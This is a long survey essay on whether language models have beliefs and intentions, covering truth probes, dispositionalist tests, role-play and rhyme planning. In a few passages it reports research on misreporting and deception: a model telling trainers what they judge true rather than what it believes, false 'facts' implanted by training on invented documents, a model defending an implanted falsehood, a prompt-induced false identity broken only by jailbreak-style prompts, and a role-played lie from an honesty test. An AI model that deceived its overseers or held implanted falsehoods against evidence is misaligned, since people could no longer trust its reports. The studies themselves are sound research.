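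"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four requirements for a representation to count as a belief, each of which can be met by degrees. The first is accuracy on questions the model should know the answers to. The second is coherence. If the model treats "Paris is in France" as true, it should treat "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The third is uniformity, which requires the representation to mark truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or people. The fourth is that the model must use the representation in determining its output.

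Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people can have false beliefs. They concede that someone could train a model on carefully chosen falsehoods and give it terrible beliefs. They ask for accuracy because researchers can test it, and because true beliefs would help explain why models do so well. Davidson's interpreter makes the same assumption about a speaker of an unknown language. She starts by supposing that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and only later can she discover where the speaker is wrong.

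Grace Helton has argued that believers must also be able to change their beliefs in response to strong evidence. A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations change when a user supplies new information. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that a model could have occurrent beliefs even if what it stores in its weights is too rigid to count as standing belief.

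### Early probes for truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes did very well. But the statements included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not a general representation of truth.

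*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) explains that Collin Burns and colleagues used the logical relation between a statement and its negation instead of labels. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of *p*, it should give "Paris is not in France" a probability of 1 − *p*. They searched the model's activations for a probe that met this condition, and reported that its results often matched the truth even when the model gave a wrong answer. However, many properties besides truth also meet this condition. For example, a probe that had learned what is true in a Sherlock Holmes story could pass, because either a statement or its negation holds in the story too. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

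Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported simpler probes that worked across topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that uses only the wording of each sentence. Probes trained on number comparisons, with both "larger than" and "smaller than", correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about what Spanish words mean in English, while the wording classifier got only 49 per cent right. Because number comparisons and translations share so little wording, this is good evidence that the probes had found something more like truth than wording.

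Another comparison shows how easily a probe can detect something other than truth. When researchers trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, the probe for a model with 13 billion weights was right 7 per cent of the time, and the probe for a model with 70 billion, 55 per cent. The smaller model's probe got nearly every answer backwards, presumably because it had learned to respond to a large number followed by a small one, which makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false.

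### What newer probes have found

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of four small models. Their probes use the formula

*P*(true) = σ(*w* · *h*),

where *h* is the list of activations at the end of the statement, minus the average for the training examples, and *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the weighted sum into a probability. Researchers call *w* a truth direction, because one can picture each statement as a point in space and *w* as an arrow. The further a point lies along the arrow, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

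They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher. In the model they studied most closely, which has 32 layers, probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated sentences. By the middle layers they classified both kinds correctly. So the network seems to represent something tied to the form of the sentence at first, and truth only later. This may explain some of the earlier failures with negation, since researchers who look at too early a layer will find that feature instead of truth.

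The probes did less well on statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements about five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about which statements were true, but in a different form. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also did poorly on sums with two or three.

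Not all of this counts against belief. A person who reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" may have no opinion about it until she has done the sum, and a small model may never be able to do it. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a low score on hard sums might just mean that the model didn't know. Probes trained on arithmetic also worked much better on simple facts about cities when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. Those trained on two-operation sums then averaged 0.96 on such facts. Perhaps the models did not assess every sentence they processed, just as people can read a sentence aloud without considering whether it is true.

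The evidence against uniformity is stronger. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises work by Ying and colleagues, who argue that models have a range of truth directions, some of which work across many subjects and others in only one. This makes it harder to measure what a model believes, because a probe that works for geography may fail for medicine. But it is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs. If neuroscientists discovered that a person's brain stored facts about places and facts about people in different ways, we would not conclude that the person had no beliefs about one or the other. Herrmann and Levinstein say they ask for uniformity partly because it is useful to researchers. Failures of coherence are more serious, because if a model represented both "seven is larger than two" and "two is larger than seven" as true, it would be hard to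 say what it believed about the numbers.

Marks and Tegmark also looked for evidence that models use truth directions. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false and shifted its activations along the direction they had found. This changed the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False", so the direction affects at least how the model answers this question. Beliefs usually affect much more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers made the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be better evidence that the representation guides its choices. Even this test requires some idea of the model's goal, because a model whose goal was to get its user wet would also benefit from true beliefs about umbrellas.

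### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a representation could meet all four of these requirements and still not be a belief. They rely on Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. Maria may believe that there is enough milk for breakfast, but if ten guests are coming and running out would be embarrassing, she may plan as if there were not, and so accept something she does not believe. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same from one situation to another.

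A state of acceptance could be mostly accurate, fairly coherent, present across many topics and important for behaviour, so a probe that found such a state would not show that the model believed anything. To tell acceptance from belief, researchers would have to raise the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed, and see how the model behaved each time. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study behaviour in varied settings. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

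This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence in the prompt and record both the activations and the answers. If a truth direction changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, while another internal state changed with both, they would have a reason to call the first belief and the second acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are precise enough for this, but they do not say that studying a network's internal states is useless.

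Behaviour alone can also be ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that learns to answer questions about the weather. It might report what it believes, or it might give whatever answer its trainers would judge to be true. As long as the trainers judge correctly, these two policies produce the same answers. The paper proves that no training method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof is about training rather than belief, but inferring a system's beliefs from its behaviour poses a similar difficulty. More varied questions may help distinguish the two policies, but only where someone can find out the right answer independently. If nobody can check whether the sun was shining, evidence about the system's internal states may be the only way to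 tell whether its answer reflects what it believes.

Representationalists can use both internal and behavioral evidence, because they hold that a belief is a representation that plays a certain role, which includes influencing what its owner says and does. Researchers have used probes and interventions to find representations of board positions, locations, and something close to truth for simple facts. To show that any of these is a belief, they would also have to show that it guides the model in much the same way when the wording, the stakes or the task changes.

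## Whether language models behave as believers do

Dispositionalists and interpretationists hold that a model has beliefs if and only if its answers, inferences and actions follow the pattern of a believer's, whatever internal states a probe finds. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, calls such views "superficialist" because they make belief depend on facts that are fairly easy to observe, not on the wiring of a brain or a network.

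Schwitzgebel defends superficialism by imagining people who act, feel and reason just as we do but have very different brains. If we kept the word "belief" for ourselves and said that these people had "schmeliefs", we would soon want a third word for what both groups had in common. We would use it far more than the other two, since we rarely know how someone's brain works and mostly want to know what they will do, feel and conclude. He thinks "belief" already has this broader meaning.

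### The pattern of a believer

Schwitzgebel's own account of belief also includes conscious experience, but he doesn't expect scientists to agree soon about whether any AI system is conscious, and in the meantime people will want to talk about what chatbots think. He therefore proposes the term "belief*" for a state with the behaviour and inferences of belief, whether or not any experience goes with them. Roughly, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

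1. It consistently gives that answer, in one wording or another, when someone asks.
2. It often brings the fact in when it is relevant to something else.
3. It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
4. When the fact and its other beliefs* together imply something that matters to what it is writing, it usually writes the conclusion or becomes readier to write it.
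5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against the fact.

A model fails the last condition, and so does not behave like a believer, if it drops a claim whenever a user objects or keeps it no matter what evidence the user produces. Maria, for example, should stop believing there is milk if her flatmate tells her that he finished it last night, but not if he only asks "Are you sure?" five times.

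Schwitzgebel thought the models of early 2025 failed these conditions on many topics. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes refused to choose. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He found the models much more consistent on widely known facts, such as the capital of France.

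Later models may do better on the periodic table, but their answers will presumably still waver on some topics. This doesn't count against the beliefs they have about other topics. If a person praised waffles on Monday and eggs on Tuesday, we would conclude that she had no settled view about breakfast, but we would still think her capable of having views. Schwitzgebel sees no sharp line between belief* and what he calls "wobbly responding", and recommends asking whether attributing belief* is good enough for the purpose at hand.

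In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes an informal test that bears on whether a model uses what it says. ChatGPT 3.5 told him that the novelist Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to visit the town where her favourite author was married. The replies were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the chatbot the belief that Balzac was married there. But on another trial it said that Balzac was married in Paris, so whether it met Schwitzgebel's first condition depends on how often this happened.

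### Facts implanted by training

A model may answer questions about Balzac well because its training text contained similar questions. Researchers have more control if they give a model a new "fact" themselves and see how it uses it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were believable, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and a few were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

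They compared three methods. The simplest was to assert the claim in a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions of the prompt and used the one that worked best. The second method was to alter particular weights to change the model's answer about a subject. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

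One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, rather than the usual 350. To test whether the model would use this claim, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate should rise if the model applied the claim, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one. Models that had a false claim in their prompt or had trained on the documents usually applied it, unless the claim was absurd. Altering particular weights worked badly, and often changed one consequence of a claim without changing the rest.

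The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the claims when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it what was wrong with a passage that relied on the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to convince Claude that Claude was wrong.

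The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. The claims persisted about as strongly after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none. One reasoning trace described 350 degrees as common advice for baking cakes but still concluded with 450.

This is good evidence, with some reservations, that training can produce much of the behavior expected of a believer. The researchers left out replies that the judge found ambiguous, so the results may make the models look more decided than they were. The invented documents also described some of the claims' implications, so a model may sometimes have repeated a conclusion instead of inferring it. Repetition is less likely for the oven code, which looks very little like the documents.

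The results for the absurd claims were mixed. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked for criticism of a passage stating it. A representationalist might say that the model had stored both laws and that the wording of the request determined which one it retrieved. Schwitzgebel would count this as partial belief.

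When models had only read a claim in a prompt, ordinary truth probes usually classified it as true, just as they did after training on documents, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A dispositionalist would judge belief by the models' responses to the challenge. She would also give no weight to the stricter probes that Slocum and colleagues trained on a smaller model, which could tell most implanted falsehoods from facts. The researchers warn that these probes may have detected something other than disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does.

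Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief. But Claude's objections were good, and a believer should sometimes give way to good objections. The trained model had some excuse for standing firm, since a person who had read 40,000 documents that took a hot oven for granted would not change her mind because one stranger disagreed. Even so, we can't tell from the debate whether the model has a belief that rests on this evidence or a fixed habit of defending the claim. Researchers could test this by giving one group of models strong evidence against a claim and having users merely insist to another group that it is wrong. If the models have beliefs, those given evidence should change their answers more often. Models that gave way equally often in both groups would be compliant, and models that never gave way would be rigid.

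### When a failure counts against belief

When a model solves a problem but fails after someone changes a detail, critics often conclude that it never had the ability its success suggested. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy and reply that the failure may have another explanation. Linguists distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they manage to do on a given occasion). A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to its letters. The error reflects the form in which they receive the word more than their ability to count.

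People also make systematic mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to models' mistakes on a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and a surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when users changed the story so that the mother had died. They may have matched the question to a familiar one too quickly, as people do with Moses, and nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

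A representationalist can excuse such failures as failures to retrieve a stored belief. A dispositionalist can excuse a failure only if she can say what interfered with the disposition, and only if the model behaves as a believer would once the interference stops. For "strawberry", she can point to the way models receive text, and we can test that explanation by spelling the word out letter by letter and seeing whether the count improves. She has no explanation that specific for Claude's contradictory answer about manganese.

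Other critics say that a chatbot's answer just results from predicting tokens, so we don't need beliefs to explain it. But Millière and Buckner point out that a system that predicts tokens may also be reasoning, so the two explanations need not compete. Grzankowski and colleagues add that critics must show that the explanation without beliefs is better. They argue that token-prediction explanations are uninformative because they would fit any output equally well, whereas attributing a belief lets us predict what the model will do next. They accept that critics have a stronger case about consciousness, because models are trained on countless descriptions of feelings, which could fully explain why the models write such descriptions.

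Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute undemanding mental states such as beliefs and desires to chatbots unless we find a reason not to. They compare a chatbot to a pen pal who writes coherently for years but whom we have never met. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who rules out machine minds from the start, but the pen pal's letters are stronger evidence of such states than a chatbot's text is. When she writes that it is raining, we can be fairly sure that she will take an umbrella, because people who write such things generally behave accordingly. Developers train chatbots to produce the writing itself, so we can't assume that the other behavior comes with it.

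### What a prompt can change

Some claims in a prompt are much harder to dislodge than others. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then answered as Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop. It stopped only when they gave it convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen, or used prompts like those people use to get around a model's safety training. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be some far-fetched character, did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

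Gemini might instead have been following its instructions. Smith and colleagues answer that it would then have kept to its new identity just as firmly when they told it to pretend. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies that build products on a model often give it a new name in a system prompt, and training may reward the model for keeping such a name while allowing it to drop a pretence. A further test would be whether Gemini used its new identity elsewhere, for example when asked which company had trained it or which earlier models it had replaced.

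If Gemini did change its mind, that may have been reasonable. Gemini has only its training and its prompt to go on, and system prompts are often accurate, whereas a woman who finds a note saying that she is someone else has a lifetime of memories that contradict it. A claim about baking conflicts with far more of what a model has learned, which may be why Slocum and colleagues' models gave it up so readily when they had only read it in a prompt. Perhaps models weigh a claim in a prompt against everything else they have learned, as a believer should. To test this, researchers would have to vary how plausible the claims were while keeping the prompts otherwise alike.

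Smith and colleagues, who use the intentional stance themselves, think that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. This makes models' beliefs hard to study. We can test whether a dog believes there is food on the table by changing the situation and watching the dog. A chatbot's situation consists of text, so any change to it may also alter the belief or lead the chatbot to play a part.

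The usual way to check what people say is to watch what they do, but this also works poorly for chatbots. A chatbot that only converses does nothing but write, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write software or operate other programs, because their actions can conflict with what they say. The smart oven was a modest test of this kind, because the code, if someone used it, would set the temperature for real cakes.

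### Playing a part

A model sometimes writes things it plainly does not believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, in which the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. Something has gone wrong that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene like one from a thriller, in which the agent snaps to attention, shows no emotion and gives his word that all the documents are safe.

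The agent is lying, so his reply doesn't express what he believes. He believes that something has gone wrong, but there is no reason to attribute this belief to Gemini, which may not believe the facility is real. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they were likely to encounter such prompts in ordinary use, the newer and larger ones mostly answered no. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini.

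Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of chatbots' conversation in general as role-play. Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that users can then understand a chatbot's character through its beliefs and desires, as they would a character in a novel, without supposing that anything really has them. Shanahan and colleagues offer this mainly as a useful way of thinking, and avoid strong claims about what lies behind the character. Shevlin calls a stronger view "mere roleplayers": chatbots have no mental states, although it is often useful to talk as if they did. He contrasts it with the "mindless machines" view, on which such talk is both false and inappropriate, and with his own suggestion that chatbots may be "minimal cognitive agents", which literally have some beliefs and desires.

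Role-play helps explain some otherwise baffling remarks by language models. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claudius could do nothing that matched these claims, so a dispositionalist has no reason to say it believed it had a body. The claims are easier to understand as part of playing a human shopkeeper.

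Shevlin objects that role-play normally needs someone to play the role. We can predict what an angry character will say because an actor or author, who has real beliefs, knows how angry people talk. If a chatbot has no beliefs, something else must explain why we can predict its character so well. A defender of the role-play view can answer that models have absorbed the patterns in an enormous amount of human writing. Shevlin compares this to a game the Surrealists played, in which each person added to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result could make sense even though nobody had planned it. He thinks the comparison suits base models, whose tone and personality shift unpredictably, but not assistants that pursue a task consistently, search the web and take in new information.

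That difference matters more than whether anyone is playing the part. Suppose a company tells a chatbot to be Sophie, a cheerful travel clerk, and connects it to a booking system. It looks up the trains to Lyon, finds that the 9:40 is full and books a seat on the 10:40. Sophie is a character, but the information about the trains is real and guides a real booking, which would change if the timetable did. The secret service agent's beliefs affect only what happens in his story. An interpretationist can therefore say that the clerk believes the 9:40 is full, and still treat her claim to have grown up in Lyon as part of the story.

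Shevlin's own framework depends on a distinction between deep and shallow concepts. Some people have no mental images but can still work out whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say they solve the problem without images, rather than with images of an unusual kind. This suggests that mental imagery is a deep concept, meaning that it depends on how the mind does something as well as what it achieves. Shevlin thinks belief is shallower. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against eating it, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, without wondering how her brain manages this. A chatbot might therefore have beliefs while lacking deep states such as nausea.

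He also suggests treating belief as varying along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence, how widely the believer uses it in reasoning and how much emotion goes with it. Human beliefs vary in these ways. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but don't reconcile this with their other beliefs. A model that calculates with the wrong law of gravity and also recognises it as false would score low on use in reasoning, while the same model's belief that Paris is in France might score high. Assessing each belief this way seems more informative than a single verdict on whether language models have beliefs.

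### Answering questions or making moves

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever's book *Going the Whole Hog* argues that AI systems have a broad range of mental states, but takes no position on whether they are conscious.

Chatbots answer questions in the everyday sense, but so does a ticket machine that displays the time of the next train, and few people would say it has beliefs about trains. Answering a question requires belief if it means telling someone what one takes to be true, rather than just producing the right information on request, but a sceptic will deny that chatbots answer in that sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot, unlike the ticket machine, can deal with almost any question and explain what it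 meant. This is a good reply, but it relies on how varied and coherent the answers are, which is the pattern dispositionalists were already looking for.

Frankish denies that chatbots answer questions in the fuller sense, even though he thinks they have millions of beliefs. Like Dennett, he infers desires from needs, and he can't see what need a chatbot would satisfy by informing or advising anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, which gets neither pleasure nor company from chess. He thinks the simplest interpretation is that the computer wants to play chess and the chatbot wants to play what he calls the chat game. A player in this game receives text from an unknown source and must reply with text that people would find informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it believed that Balzac was married there and that naming the town was a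 good move, not because it was trying to tell Frankish anything.

If chatbots only play a game with words, perhaps their beliefs are only about words. ChatGPT might believe that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" earns approval, and have no belief about Balzac. Frankish suspects that interpreting its beliefs as being about sentences or about Balzac would predict the same replies, which on his view makes these two ways of describing one pattern. That may be right for a system that only writes. Schwitzgebel, however, imagines a robot nurse's assistant that left pills in a drawer yesterday, before someone moved them. At pill time it goes to that drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. We can predict where the robot will go if we attribute to it a belief about the pills, but not if we attribute only a belief about which sentences earn approval.

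Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less convincing than the evidence about representation. They point out that nearly every theory explains belief partly through dispositions to act, so a chatbot whose network represents the world might still not believe anything. That depends on whether its output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave the question open. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about agents that keep written records and plan from them. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on any viable narrow dispositionalist or interpretationist theory.

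### Who the believer would be

Anyone who attributes beliefs to a language model has to say what has them. Frankish mentions three candidates: the model as a type, such as GPT-4; a particular copy running on a server; and a single chat session. He sets the type aside because abstract things don't cause anything, and settles on the running copy, though he allows that there may be a case for the session. One problem with choosing the copy is that a company usually runs many copies of a model at once, and two replies in the same conversation may come from different ones. The software supplies the whole conversation again for each reply, so the user notices nothing and whatever the chatbot had learned about her is still available.

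Dispositionalists can ask what the dispositions belong to. Every copy of a model will name Paris as the capital of France, whatever the conversation, because training has fixed this in the weights. If a user mentions that she has two cats, only her conversation will reflect it. Shevlin points out that many beliefs of this second kind last only while the information remains in the text a model can take in at once, or stay with one user's account if the chatbot has a memory. Whether Gemini calls itself Qwen depends on the system prompt. While one copy of Gemini was insisting to Smith and colleagues that it was Qwen, other copies with the same weights were presumably telling people that they were Gemini. If the weights were the believer, they would have held both beliefs at once.

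The best candidate for a believer in an ordinary chat is therefore the model as it runs in one conversation, because only there are all these dispositions found together. If the user with two cats says she is moving to the capital of France, the chatbot can suggest that she look for a vet in Paris, using both what it learned in training and what she has told it. A great many short-lived believers would then share the belief that Paris is the capital of France, as people do. A believer that lasts for ten minutes is a strange idea, but many ordinary beliefs, such as where someone has just put her glasses, last no longer.

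A persona is a less useful candidate for what holds the beliefs. The same character, "Sophie", may appear in thousands of conversations, but her beliefs about the trains differ from one to the next. Within a single conversation, if Sophie really books the seat, it makes little difference whether we say that she or the chatbot believes the 9:40 is full.

Agents with written records can last much longer. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file, together with the way the program uses that sentence. In the simulated village of 2023, one agent planned a Valentine's Day party, invited all the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and used their suggestions, which it could do because the program had put what they said into its memory. The file was long, so the program retrieved only the entries that the model rated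 as important and relevant. An entry that it never retrieved would affect nothing, and so would not be a belief. The developers could also have replaced the model with a newer one and kept the file. The agent would still have known whom it had invited, even with different weights and a new conversation at each step.

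## What it takes for an AI agent to have intentions and goals

The agent that planned a Valentine's Day party in the simulated village needed a record of whom it had invited. A person giving that party would also have decided to hold it and would want her guests to come. People who say that an agent "is trying" to do something may mean that it has desires and has made decisions as she has, or they may mean much less.

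People who say that an AI agent has a goal may mean only that its behaviour tends towards an outcome. If every path in a village leads to the café, residents who wander at random will often end up there, although nothing in them represents the café. Or they may mean that the agent represents a goal, so that one of its internal states specifies an outcome and steers it there. Ward thinks that such representations help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions inside or outside it vary. A resident who represents the café as her destination will find another route if workmen close the path.

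An agent can have a goal without intending to pursue it. Maria may want to go to a party and also want an early night, and while she is torn between them she intends neither. Similarly, an AI agent could have states that push it towards several outcomes without having settled on any of them.

### Commitment and the question "why?"

On Bratman's account, an intention settles what to do. Suppose Maria decides on Monday to give a party on Saturday. She stops weighing it against an early night, and doesn't reopen the question unless something changes, such as her kitchen flooding. Her decision also means she has to choose the food and the guests. It rules out some options, so when a friend offers her a train ticket for Saturday, she turns it down without comparing the trip with the party. Bratman thinks people need states like this because they don't have time to work out afresh at every moment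 what would be best.

On this account, judging whether a machine has intentions requires observing it over time. Suppose a neighbour invites the party-planning agent to go fishing on Valentine's Day. If the agent accepts but keeps sending out party invitations, it was not committed to the party. A committed agent that hears the café will be closed should look for another room before giving up, and it should not drop the party just because someone asks whether it is sure.

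Anscombe begins with actions instead of inner states. For her, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. A man asked why he is moving his arm up and down might answer that he is pumping, and that he is pumping to fill the tank in the house. His answers show how each thing he is doing is a means to the next. The question still applies if he answers "for no particular reason", but not if he says "I didn't know I was doing that". A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith. He is then sawing intentionally, but not sawing Smith's plank intentionally, even though he makes only one set of movements.

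Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, so a machine needs more than a fluent answer to "Why did you do that?" to pass her test. A chatbot will give a fluent answer, but it normally has the record of the conversation among its inputs and could infer a plausible reason from that, as a stranger could. Researchers could give the same record to a second model and ask it for the reason. If the model that acted explains its behaviour no better than the second model does, its answers are interpretations of its own conduct rather than the knowledge Anscombe had in mind.

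Some evidence suggests that models' reports about themselves don't always depend on the text alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and examined how this changed its reports about its internal states. The models noticed the concept and identified it correctly, but only in some scenarios. They also showed some ability to recall their earlier internal representations and tell them apart from text they had received. But noticing a concept shows much less self-knowledge than knowing why one acted.

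### A rhyme chosen in advance

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for intentions among the internal representations that researchers have found in language models. The abstract of his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* reports a mixed result, which he explains in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*). He judges the representations by five features of human intentions. Intentions direct behaviour instead of describing the world. They can concern next summer as well as the next second. They can be abstract, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job but hasn't decided which. They also involve commitment and play a role in planning.

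One of his candidates is the "function vector", which Eric Todd and colleagues found by giving models short lists of examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model usually continues with "down". The researchers found a pattern of activation that helps produce such opposites. When they inserted it as a model processed the word "common" without any examples, the model answered "rare". They found other patterns for translating English into Spanish and for naming countries' capitals. These representations direct behaviour, and they are abstract, since the one for opposites doesn't specify a particular word.

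The other candidate comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on how Claude writes verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could have picked the rhyme in advance and written the line to lead up to it. The researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. This feature influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers suppressed it, the line became unlikely to end in "rabbit".

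Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found something similar in a range of models, including some with only a billion weights. By changing a model's activations at the end of one line, they could change the rhyme in the next line and the words leading up to it. So the network must prepare for a word some way ahead, which is good evidence against the idea that a model that outputs one token at a time can't take account of where its sentence is going.

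Williams thinks the case for planning is fairly strong, but that these representations probably fall furthest short of intentions in commitment. Features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. The software then picks each word at random according to the probabilities the network gives it, so in Williams's hypothetical example, ten runs produce "rabbit" seven times and another rhyme three times. A person can *want* to visit Denmark and Thailand on the same dates, but she would be making a mistake if she intended to visit both. The model's features are more like desires in this respect, because each one makes an ending more likely without ruling out the rest.

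A random choice can still lead to an intention. If Maria tossed a coin to choose between Denmark and Thailand and then booked her flights, she would intend to go to whichever country came up, and she would be committed because she stuck with the result. In the poem, the ending isn't settled until the software has picked enough words that only one ending fits. After "His hunger was like a starving", for example, "habit" hardly fits. By that point the written words constrain the ending more than the features did, because every later step depends on them.

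Williams is also unsure whether the features direct anything in the full sense. They cause certain outputs, but a heart also causes a thumping sound, and that is not its function. On theories like Millikan's, a feature's function depends on what training selected it to do. In pretraining, the network predicts words that people have already written, so a feature that prepares for a rhyme may have survived because it improved predictions, not because it produced verse. Later training, which scores text the model itself has written, could give the same feature the function of producing verse. Williams therefore suggests that some models may have representations whose function is to direct, while others have only representations that happen to do so.

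Friedman and Duede describe a method for settling such questions, though they doubt that current tools are reliable enough for it. Researchers would list the functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, then classify an internal state by whichever list it matched. The rabbit feature illustrates another difficulty, since it matches part of the list for intentions and part of the list for desires. Williams may be right that some states fall between the two, and that describing how they resemble intentions is more informative than saying whether they are intentions.

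An agent that keeps notes is a better test of commitment than a single line of verse, where the whole plan is over in a few words. If the agent writes "hold the party in the café on the 14th" and its program supplies this note at every later step, the note can lead it to treat the plan as settled, send invitations, and turn down a fishing trip on that day. The note would then play most of the role Bratman gives to an intention, even if no activation inside the network lasted from one step to the next. The note alone would not be enough, since an agent might copy out a plan and then ignore it.

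### How goal-directed is a mouse?

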